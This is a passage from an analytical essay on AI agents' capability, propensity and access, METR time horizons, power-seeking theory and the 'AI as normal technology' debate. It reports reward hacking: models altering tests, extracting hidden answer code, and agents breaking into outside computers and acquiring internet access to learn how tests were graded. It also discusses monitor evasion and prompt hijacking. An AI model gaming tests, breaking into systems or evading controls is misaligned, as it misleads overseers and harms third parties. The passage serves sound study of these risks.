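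The usual reply to Margaryan is that risk depends on behaviour. Farmers fence in a bull because it can hurt people, even though it is not morally responsible for anything. Chan and colleagues state that their paper is not about consciousness or moral agency, and that calling a system agentic does not shift responsibility away from people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise do not require an agent to have human-like mental states, since a robot could navigate a room and perform complicated tasks there without having beliefs like ours.

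Chan and colleagues' use of "agency" doesn't answer Margaryan's claim about what agency is. Margaryan means human agency, while Chan and colleagues chose a narrow sense of the word to challenge the idea that developers fully control what their systems do. Both can be right. In law, "agent" has yet another meaning, a person who acts on someone else's behalf. Margaryan is also right that people may still set an AI system's goals, which talk of agents can hide. Miehling and colleagues distinguish autonomy over means from autonomy over ends, and their definition requires only autonomy over means. In the payroll example, the accountant gave the agent its goal, and the agent found its own way to the template.

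However, an AI system can cause harm even if it chooses only how to reach a goal, and not the goal itself. It can do what its user asked in a way the user would have forbidden, if the instructions did not rule it out. Researchers call this specification gaming, and *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* traces it to how people specify the task, not to a fault in the learning algorithm. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet altered tests to pass them.

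Margaryan also argues that if AI lacks agency, it is a tool, and a human should be in control of it. But people can lose control of a system that has no mind. The Morris worm had no intentions and could not reflect, yet Morris could not stop it once he had released it.

The reply would fail if only something with a mind could choose a harmful step. Margaryan's four conditions can refer either to experience or to behaviour. If they refer to experience, machines may well lack all four, but an agent that lacks them can still wreck a payroll file. If they refer to behaviour, current agents already meet some of them in part. For example, a coding agent can draft a plan, run the program to see whether the plan worked, and revise it if it didn't. Chai and Railton count planning and self-monitoring among seven capacities that make up agency, and they are willing to call even a robot vacuum cleaner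 a very limited agent. Machines seem furthest from meeting the condition of self-reflection, and this may make them more dangerous. A bookkeeper told to delete some records might stop and ask whether the order was proper, while a machine that lacks self-reflection might not.

Mitchell and colleagues side with Margaryan on the concept of agency but also accept the behavioural reply. They doubt that AI systems have genuine agency, because nobody has shown that these systems have beliefs, desires or reasons in the traditional sense. They still conclude that the more control a user hands over to a system, the greater the risk to people.

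In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle reject the terms that both sides use. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is a status that people attribute to one another, and sometimes to machines, in particular social settings. In one study they cite, some people who talked to a chatbot saw it as an agent and others did not. If they are right, it makes no sense to say that a system has "increasing agency", and they criticise Chan and colleagues for saying so.

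Step 2 does not need the word. We can check the records to see whether a person approved a command before the software ran it and whether anyone's instructions mentioned the template. But Timaite and Castelle are right that some of what the scales measure depends on more than the model. Directness of impact, for example, depends on how people have arranged their work around the software. If the accountant's manager insists on approving every command, the payroll agent's impact becomes much less direct, even though the model has not changed.

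## What capability is and how it limits possible harm

Step 3 of the argument is that the harm an AI agent can do depends on what it is able and allowed to do, regardless of what its users intend. Being able to do something is different from being allowed to do it, and we could know both without knowing how often the agent causes harm.

### Capability, propensity and access

Consider the risk that an accountant's payroll agent sends an employee's salary to the wrong bank account. The agent's capability is whether it could do this if it tried, or if someone tried to make it. It would have to find the payment file, work out the format and get a changed account number past the program's checks. Its propensity is how likely it is to try when it has the chance, for instance after reading an invoice in which a fraudster has hidden an instruction. Its access is the accounts, software, money, networks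 and machines that people have connected it to. Here, the accountant would have to have given it a login that can change payments. If capability, propensity or access is missing, the agent won't misdirect the salary.

This way of thinking about danger is older than modern AI. In "Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma", a 1958 article on the arms race, the American political scientist J. David Singer described the threat one government perceives from another as estimated capability multiplied by estimated intent. If either is zero, so is the perceived threat. French nuclear submarines could destroy London, but few Londoners worry about them, because they think France has no wish to do so. Singer was describing what governments fear, which may be far from the truth, and he had in mind opponents with intentions. An AI agent might do harm without having any intentions, so "propensity"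 is a better word for it than "intent".

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) applied a similar distinction to AI models. They argued that developers should test a model's ability to cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, separately from its propensity to do so. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including finding and exploiting security flaws, deceiving people and helping to acquire weapons. They also suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm "*assuming* misuse and/or misalignment". Misalignment here means that the model uses its abilities harmfully without anyone misusing it.

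That rule is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes that someone or something will misuse the capability. It helps a developer decide how strong the safeguards need to be, but it doesn't estimate how much harm to expect. Shevlane and colleagues discuss access mainly as part of deployment, which greatly increases a model's exposure to the outside world. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues treat access as a separate factor. They consider a system's capabilities, its propensities and the setting where people deploy it.

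### Expected harm as a sum

We can write the number of harmful events to expect in a year as the sum of two terms, one for misuse and one for the agent's own actions:

misuse = users × share who mean harm × chance that the system's help succeeds

own actions = runs × propensity × access × capability

A run is one job, from the goal to the final answer. Propensity is the chance that a run includes a harmful attempt, which need not be intentional. Access is the share of those attempts in which the agent has the connections it needs, and capability is the chance that an attempt succeeds when it has them. Harm from a hijacked agent is classed under the agent's own actions, because the attacker is not one of its users and studying those users would not reveal the attacker.

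Judging risk only by who uses a system, and for what, amounts to setting the own-actions term to zero, which is correct for a screwdriver. The broader tool view also covers the people who build and install AI. Its defenders can keep the term and rightly point out that people decide how many runs there are and what the agent can reach. But they still can't work out the term without knowing the agent's capability and propensity, which they can learn only by examining the agent.

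The numbers in this example are invented. If users start 100 million runs a year and one run in a million includes a harmful attempt, there are 100 harmful attempts a year.

| | Attempts a year | Share with access | Chance of success | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 100 | 10% | 1% | 0.1 |
| Strong model | 100 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Strong model with less access | 100 | 1% | 50% | 0.5 |

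With the weak model, a harmful event happens about once in ten years. With the strong model, it happens five times a year, even though the users and their purposes are the same. Reducing access to a tenth of what it was removes most of the increase, but the rate is still five times that of the weak model. To get back to once in ten years, the company would have to reduce access to 0.2% of attempts or make the model fifty times less likely to try.

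Capability affects misuse too. If 10 million people use a system and one in 100,000 of them intends serious harm, that is 100 people. If the system's help succeeds 1% of the time, one of them causes harm that they could not have caused without it, and if it succeeds 50% of the time, 50 do. For some harms, though, nobody knows how much difference AI makes. Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, notes in its summary of the 2026 safety report that it is uncertain how much AI's weapons-related abilities raise real-world risk, because producing such weapons also involves practical obstacles.

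### Where the sum misleads

The sum gives an average, which can hide the risk of a rare disaster. Copies of one model have the same connection strengths, so a hidden instruction that hijacks one copy will probably hijack many others. For example, two hypothetical situations could each average 0.5 harmful events a year. In the first, the events are independent, so most years have none and a year with ten is practically impossible. In the second, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that somebody discovers a trick that works on every copy, causing 500 harmful events within days. A company could pay compensation in the first situation, but it might not survive the second.

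The factors also influence one another. Shevlane and colleagues' list of dangerous capabilities includes breaking out of the environment in which a model runs and exploiting gaps in the systems that monitor it. An agent that can do these things may gain access that nobody gave it. In the example above, the strong model might find a password that the weak one would have missed. If this raised its access from 10% to 20%, the yearly figure would double to 10. (Access and capability together still do not amount to power, which also takes other people's cooperation.)

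More capability does not always mean more harm. Shevlane and colleagues explicitly leave out harm from models that do important tasks incompetently, but such harm matters to anyone running a payroll. Deleting a database may take a single command, which even a poor agent can issue if it has permission. A better agent will probably make such mistakes less often, though it may cause more of the harms that take skill. Defenders of the tool view can fairly raise this point against anyone who treats every improvement in AI as an added danger. It doesn't refute step 3, which concerns the worst that an agent could do.

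Propensity is especially hard to measure when harmful attempts are rare. If one run in a million includes such an attempt, a company that watches 100,000 test runs has about a 90% chance of seeing none. It could then say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 30 in a million, thirty times the true rate. Capability is easier to check because testers can tell a model to try something instead of waiting for it to do so. This is a practical reason for judging a new model partly by its capabilities before anyone has used it, though turning the results into legal thresholds has its own difficulties.

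### Capable systems that never act alone

Capability and agency are different properties, and a system can have either without the other.

| | People carry out every step | The system carries out steps itself |
|---|---|---|
| Low capability | A spelling checker can do little harm in anyone's hands | A robot vacuum cleaner may knock over a vase |
| High capability | A chatbot with expert knowledge of viruses could help someone make a weapon, but takes no action itself | A coding agent with a company's passwords could help a thief, and could also do damage that nobody wanted |

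The chatbot in the lower left is a tool by almost any definition, because a person has to ask the question, read the answer and do the laboratory work. The own-actions term is zero, but the misuse term may be large, and it grows as the model's knowledge improves even if the number of malicious users stays the same. So even someone who thinks all AI is a tool has reason to judge the chatbot by its capability, just as people take more care with guns than with pillows.

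A system with little capability can do a lot of damage if it has enough access, so the upper right of the table needs a qualification too. The Morris worm could do only a few things, but it could reach a large part of the internet. A vacuum cleaner also has little capability, but it is safe largely because it can't leave the house.

Developers can move a model from the left column to the right column by adding scaffolding, so testing it as a chatbot is not enough to show how much harm it could do as an agent.

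### Personal agents

Many people's first AI agent is likely to be a personal one, such as Meta's Muse or OpenAI's Dots. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month and opened them in December to those paying $20. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). They can also keep working after the user has closed the app (Keverenge, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot might notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves.

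A user who gives an agent a standing assignment, such as watching an internet bill, no longer starts each run, so the number of runs can grow much faster than the number of users. In October 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. If each account produced one run a day, that would be about 3.65 billion runs a year. At the invented rates used above for the strong model, those runs would cause about 180 harmful events a year. This is not a forecast, but it shows why a rate of one attempt in a million is not reassuring for a popular product.

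Users have real control over what a Dot can access. They choose which accounts to connect, and in the United States they can approve its purchases through ChatGPT's wallet. OpenAI plans to give Dots their own email addresses, which will make it easy to copy an agent into a conversation but may also let strangers send it hidden instructions directly.

Users have much less control over capability. Forlini reports that in November OpenAI began sending different Dots tasks to different models to save computing power, and released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Someone who connected an email account in September could have a different model reading it by December, without changing the account, the settings or what they wanted from the agent. Anyone assessing the risk from the user's purpose alone would miss this change.

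### How METR measures capability

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

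METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates instead.
2. It puts the model in suitable scaffolding and tries this out on a small set of practice tasks, so that it can fix any failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability.
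3. It runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human working time.

In the standard version the curve is logistic in the logarithm of time, which we can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *b* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Suppose, for illustration, that *h* is 8 hours and *b* is 1. The model then has an 80% chance on a two-hour task and a 25% chance on a 24-hour task, and it reaches 99% only on tasks of about five minutes.

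An employer may need a success rate close to 99%. Someone trying to break into a computer may be satisfied with 25%, since one success is enough and failures may have few consequences. Four independent attempts at 25% would give a 68% chance of at least one success. Retrying probably helps less in practice. METR found that GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results across repeated runs on the rest.

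The time horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work by itself. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people. The people in the comparison know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

Time horizons have risen very quickly. The longest measured horizon went from GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025 to about five hours in January 2026. That month, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Only weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Bengio and colleagues gave a figure of half an hour in the same month, but for tasks that agents could complete reliably,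 a much higher standard than succeeding half the time.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, task length grows about tenfold in a year.

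A model's time horizon is good evidence that it is more capable than another model, but weaker evidence of how much more. A tenfold increase in the horizon does not mean that a model has become ten times as capable, or as dangerous. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

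### Why a test result is a lower bound

A test can establish that a capability is present much more easily than that it is absent. A model that breaks into a test server can break into servers of that kind, but if it fails, the testers have learnt only that it failed with their instructions, scaffolding and budget. Another team might get better results from the same model the following month. Shevlane and colleagues point out that users may find new ways of prompting a model after its release, and that developers may train it further or give it more access. They also list the ability to tell a test from real use as a dangerous capability, because a model that has it could behave differently when tested.

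Tests can also be too easy. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that METR's task set had few very long tasks and was nearly saturated, which made it hard to tell the strongest models apart. METR (2026) had already raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January, but by May it was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks.

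Cheating complicates the idea of a lower bound. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffolding. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs. Counting them as successes credits the model with programming it didn't do, but counting them as failures may make the score too low, because the model might also have been able to do the work honestly. Finding and extracting hidden code also takes skill, so the cheating is evidence of a different capability. METR was trying to measure capability, but the result partly reflected the model's propensity to cheat.

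The lower bound also applies only to tasks similar to those in the test. METR's tasks mostly have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This is a good reason not to assume that an agent that can do a week of well-defined programming can do a week of any job. It is not evidence that METR's measurements were wrong, because the comparison used extrapolations from them.

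How reassuring this is depends on the type of harm. Breaking into a server is much like METR's tasks because the intruder knows immediately whether it has worked, while winning an official's trust over several months offers no such immediate feedback. An agent could therefore be quite dangerous as a hacker long before it is any good at gaining people's trust.

### Uneven ability

The 2026 safety report, as quoted in a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, found that leading systems "may excel at some difficult tasks while failing at other, simpler ones". One cause is how companies train them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that training by reward has improved coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.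 When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

A single score can hide such differences. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. But as Lee explains in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Someone worried about cyberattacks might reasonably be more concerned about Fable 5.1, despite its lower overall score.

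The differences were larger when Epoch AI tried models on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that the group's staff do and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the group's index. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to pick out the most important findings.

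These results support defenders of the tool view who say that AI still needs people to direct it, at least for research of this kind. They are weaker evidence that agents are safe, because a system can be much worse than a good researcher at research and still be able to steal a password. Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. This could be dangerous in an agent with access to live accounts, since an agent that overrates its own work may be less likely to stop and ask for help.

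## Whether greater capability gives an AI system power

According to step 3, the harm an AI system can do depends on what it is able and allowed to do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that what people allow matters far more. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that its power has to increase as well. If they are right, we can learn much less about an AI system's danger by testing its capabilities than step 3 suggests.

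### From capability to power to loss of control

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and technology. On this view, power depends mostly on such resources.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fear of advanced AI as a sequence of two steps, in which capability leads to power and power leads to loss of control. Preventing either step would prevent the disaster. They write that people who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about keeping a very capable system from gaining dangerous power, and therefore concentrate on alignment, which here means ensuring that a powerful system does not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit how much power even a very capable system can get. They consider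 alignment too brittle to be the main defence, partly because a model often lacks the context that makes a request harmful (an earlier essay of theirs is titled "AI safety is not a model property").

Most of their methods come from cybersecurity and safety engineering. For the accountant's payroll agent, they might look like this:

- Least privilege means giving the agent only the access that its job requires. It can edit the code that calculates overtime, but its login cannot send payments.
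- Auditing means that staff check how well the agent does its job before the company relies on it, and again at intervals.
- Monitoring means that software watches the agent at work and alerts a person if it does something unexpected, such as opening personnel files.
- A circuit breaker stops the agent automatically when it crosses a limit, for example if total pay changes by more than 2%.

They would also make the agent's changes reversible. They don't want a person to approve every action, because the reviewer would end up approving everything without looking, or the company would lose business to a less careful competitor.

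These safeguards do not rely on the agent having good goals. A login that cannot send payments is as useful against a confused agent as against a hijacked one. Improving the model does not make it a signatory on the company's bank account. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), a later restatement of their argument, adds that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the system, so that AI cannot overcome them by improving its own design.

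They also expect organisations to hand over responsibility to AI systems gradually. If a robot was told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important.

### Why a capable agent might seek power

Their opponents reply that a capable agent may try to get round such limits even if nobody has given it a harmful goal. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) credits this argument mainly to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who made it in 2008 and 2012. The argument relies on a distinction between final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which help it achieve something else. An agent cannot fetch coffee or make paperclips if someone destroys it, and money,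 information and computing power help with both tasks. So a person who knows nothing about an agent's final goal can still predict some of the things it will seek, an idea called instrumental convergence. A payroll agent, for instance, could fix the overtime calculation more reliably with broader system access and no interruptions, so it would have a reason to seek both even if it did not want power for its own sake.

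The argument that this would lead to catastrophe needs further premises. One is the orthogonality thesis, that high intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Another is that developers will find it hard to be confident that training has removed an unwanted tendency before they release an agent. A third is that the agent is capable enough for its pursuit of power to be dangerous.

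Some philosophers have also questioned the starting point. As Tarsney reports, Gallow (2024) warned that under some definitions of power, the claim that power is useful is true but uninteresting. Thorstad (2024) examined existing theorems about power-seeking and concluded that they give little support to fears of catastrophe. Those theorems made fairly specific assumptions about the agent's goals and surroundings.

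### A proof with fewer assumptions

Tarsney set out to prove something more general. In his model, an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. It assigns each outcome a utility from 0 to 1 and always follows the path with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility weighted by probability. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws the utilities at random under three conditions:

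1. The draw favours no outcome over another, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely result.
2. The draw rules out no range of utilities in advance.
3. The agent almost certainly cares about something, meaning that it does not give every outcome the same utility.

An agent has more power, in Tarsney's sense, when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over the outcomes. In the simplest case, it can do everything it could do otherwise and something more. Suppose that one door leads to outcome A, while another lets the agent pick A, B or C. If we ignore ties, there is a one-in-three chance that the agent likes A best, in which case it doesn't care which door it takes and tosses a coin. Otherwise it takes the door with the choice. The chance that it takes that door is

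2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 5/6

Tarsney proves that a random agent is always more likely, though not certain, to choose a larger set of options than a smaller set contained within it.

The result is stronger when extra power helps with every goal. Suppose now that one door gives A, B and C equal chances, and the other lets the agent move ten percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. Every agent that prefers one outcome to another can do better behind the second door, so it will choose that door with probability 1. It will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. More money or computing power helps in roughly this way. Survival usually does too, because a surviving agent can still choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do.

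But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney shows that no ranking of *all* situations by power can predict which ones random agents will tend to choose. In an example adapted from his, an agent faces ten possible outcomes. It can either rule out one, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 25%, leaving the other nine at one in twelve each.

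| Agent | Expected utility from ruling one out | Expected utility from raising one |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased: nine outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easily pleased agent prefers protection from the one bad outcome, while the other agent prefers a better chance of the one good outcome. Nobody can predict an agent's choice without knowing something about its goals.

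Tarsney concludes that there is "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but that the claim may not be very useful for predicting what agents will do. It is more useful for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents in the model would be tempted to seek such power, unless they already expected to do very well or would lose a great deal by trying. If AI agents live in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for absolute power and seeking it is risky, the theorems may be of little help in predicting their behavior.

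The proof's weakest point as a guide to real AI is its use of random goals, because companies train their models to behave in particular ways. Tarsney doesn't claim that real agents' goals are close to random, and notes that an agent might be averse to seeking power. One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. If several friends order a pizza and each would agree to any topping the others suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. But Tarsney also points out that nobody needs a precise probability to be worried, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough.

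### Seeking power and getting it

Tarsney's conclusion is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's. His theorems concern what an agent would choose if it had the option, while Narayanan and Kapoor focus on which options people give it. An agent that would always prefer a login with more permissions still cannot send payments if its current login actually blocks them. The two sides disagree about whether capable agents can get around the limits people set, and whether people will set them at all.

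One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), objects that intelligence has historically gone together with power. It concedes that the most powerful people are not the cleverest, but says they hire clever people. It argues that an AI system needs no courage, gets goals from its users, and could hire both people and other AI systems. This is a good reason to think capability helps a system win cooperation. But access still matters, because hiring takes money and a way to pay, and people can withhold both.

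The same reply criticises Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with its help. It calls the claim "approximately true by construction", since any improvement in the AI also improves the team. The important question is whether the people still contribute anything. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, the chess champion Garry Kasparov promoted human-computer teams, but by about 2013 the human had become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess, but they attribute it to human slowness and expect few real-world tasks to be similar. The reply gives protein structure prediction as a counterexample in which speed was not the obstacle. Human accuracy had levelled off at around 40% before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

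*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the risk of extinction from AI, also argues that AI capability will not stop at the human level. It says that within a year, AI went from never winning a Go match against the worst professionals to never losing one against the best.

These examples are about capability, and a system that can predict protein structures does not gain access to a laboratory as a result. Greater capability does weaken monitoring, because a supervisor who can no longer tell a good move from a bad one will have trouble overseeing a system that acts for a company. Least privilege is less affected, because an agent's login can be set to block payments whether or not anyone understands why the agent tried to make them.

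### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson discussed the essay's main question, whether AI is normal, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He largely accepted the essay's argument about jobs but not the one about safety. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, he thinks AI brings dangers that even its developers do not foresee, which could justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that governments should first try to make society more resilient. But they also said that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Protection depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

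In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. This narrows the disagreement, since many of his opponents expect such a discontinuity.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) made their larger concessions in September, after the OpenAI test in which agents attacked Hugging Face. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models. A year earlier, they had written that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly capabilities could improve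 in particular fields such as hacking.

They still regard the incidents as mainly a security failure. They think known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that companies would do more good by spending extra money on control than on alignment. But they no longer present control as a matter of applying old techniques. They write that control is not a solved problem and that controlling more capable agents will require enough investment in it. They single out hacking as an urgent danger because its unusual properties let agents do it by themselves.

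The paper's distinction between capability and power is weakest for hacking. An agent that is good at hacking can break into computers that nobody gave it access to, so its skill can give it power in a way that skill at accounting, however great, cannot.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) draw a different lesson from the same summer. Their post for the first anniversary of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describes swarms of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how a test was being graded. Seeking internet access as a means to that end is the kind of behaviour that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. It is weaker evidence that agents seek power in general, because the access had an obvious use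 in the task. The attack also can't show whether good safeguards would hold against a capable agent, since OpenAI did not have adequate ones.

### How the predictions have held up

The 2025 essay predicted that organisations would be slow to adopt AI for tasks in which mistakes have serious consequences. One reason was the record of earlier systems, such as the company Epic's tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Other evidence was that people used generative AI lightly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. In 2025, the technology publisher O'Reilly published Sam Altman's figure that fewer than 7% of ChatGPT's paying users used its more capable reasoning models on a given day.

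In 2026 the economic evidence still fitted the prediction. Thompson accepted in May that American growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. But these figures measure AI's effect on the economy, not agents' access to systems, which grew as millions of people set up personal agents such as Muse. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that surveys of adults miss much of the use by companies, and that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote about 90% of its own code. A company that adopts such an agent for routine programming may give it access to the payroll system without deciding that AI should handle payroll. Narayanan and Kapoor may therefore be right that organisations are slow to let AI make important decisions, yet underestimate how quickly it gains access to important systems.

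Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction about markets has held up less well. They expected poorly controlled AI to be too error-prone to make business sense, and gave self-driving cars as an example. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the market leader, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and prepared to close. In 2026, however, a leading AI company ran large numbers of agents without adequate controls, as Kapoor and Narayanan now say. Customers can punish a company for a crash in the street, but not for what happens in an internal test they cannot see. The essay had noted a similar weakness in the market for social media, where people find it hard to trace harm to a product. Kapoor and Narayanan now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, which would give the companies a financial reason to be careful even when customers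 see nothing.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think that chance limits how well anyone can do at such tasks, and that people are already close to the limit. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that events have falsified both predictions or soon will. The wording of the predictions leaves this open to dispute, because they compare AI with trained people, particularly teams with simple software, and the essay does not settle how much to allow for minor human failings such as impatience. The prediction about persuasion is especially hard to test, because no researcher could ethically test whether AI can talk volunteers into ruining themselves. In the experiments that the essay discusses, participants stood to lose at most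 a £20 bonus that they could give to charity.

Of the two skills, persuasion matters more for power because it is a way to get other people's cooperation. But the prediction could be correct and still offer little protection, because an AI system need not be more persuasive than people to get that cooperation. Ordinary fraudsters already talk victims into sending them money, and an agent could try the same story on thousands of people at once.

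Better evidence would come from cases in which a company had taken the precautions that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

| Question | Would favour Narayanan and Kapoor | Would favour their opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Do safeguards hold? | Least privilege and monitoring keep stopping agents as capabilities rise | An agent gets past safeguards that a careful company had properly installed |
| Do people notice in time? | Misbehaviour comes to light while the harm is small | An agent hides its activity for months |
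| Do agents seek power in general? | They seek extra access only when a task gives them an obvious use for it | They gather money, access or computing power during many unrelated tasks |
| Do companies take precautions? | Careless companies lose customers or pay damages, and others improve | Companies keep cutting corners after serious incidents |

A long period without a serious breach would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view only if agents had been trying to get past the safeguards during that time. If the agents had never tried, the lack of breaches would be evidence that they are unlikely to try, and the safeguards would remain untested.

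## Cases in which AI agents did harm that nobody asked for

Records of real incidents are the best test of step 2, the claim that some AI systems choose and carry out steps that no person chose. The early cases did little damage. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet altered programming tests to make them pass, the user got a program that seemed to work but did not. This kind of cheating is called reward hacking, and it is older than chatbots. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program from about ten years earlier that learnt to hit the same targets repeatedly in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. In 2026, agents trying to cheat on tests broke into the computers of organisations that had nothing to do with their tasks.

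### The break-in at Hugging Face

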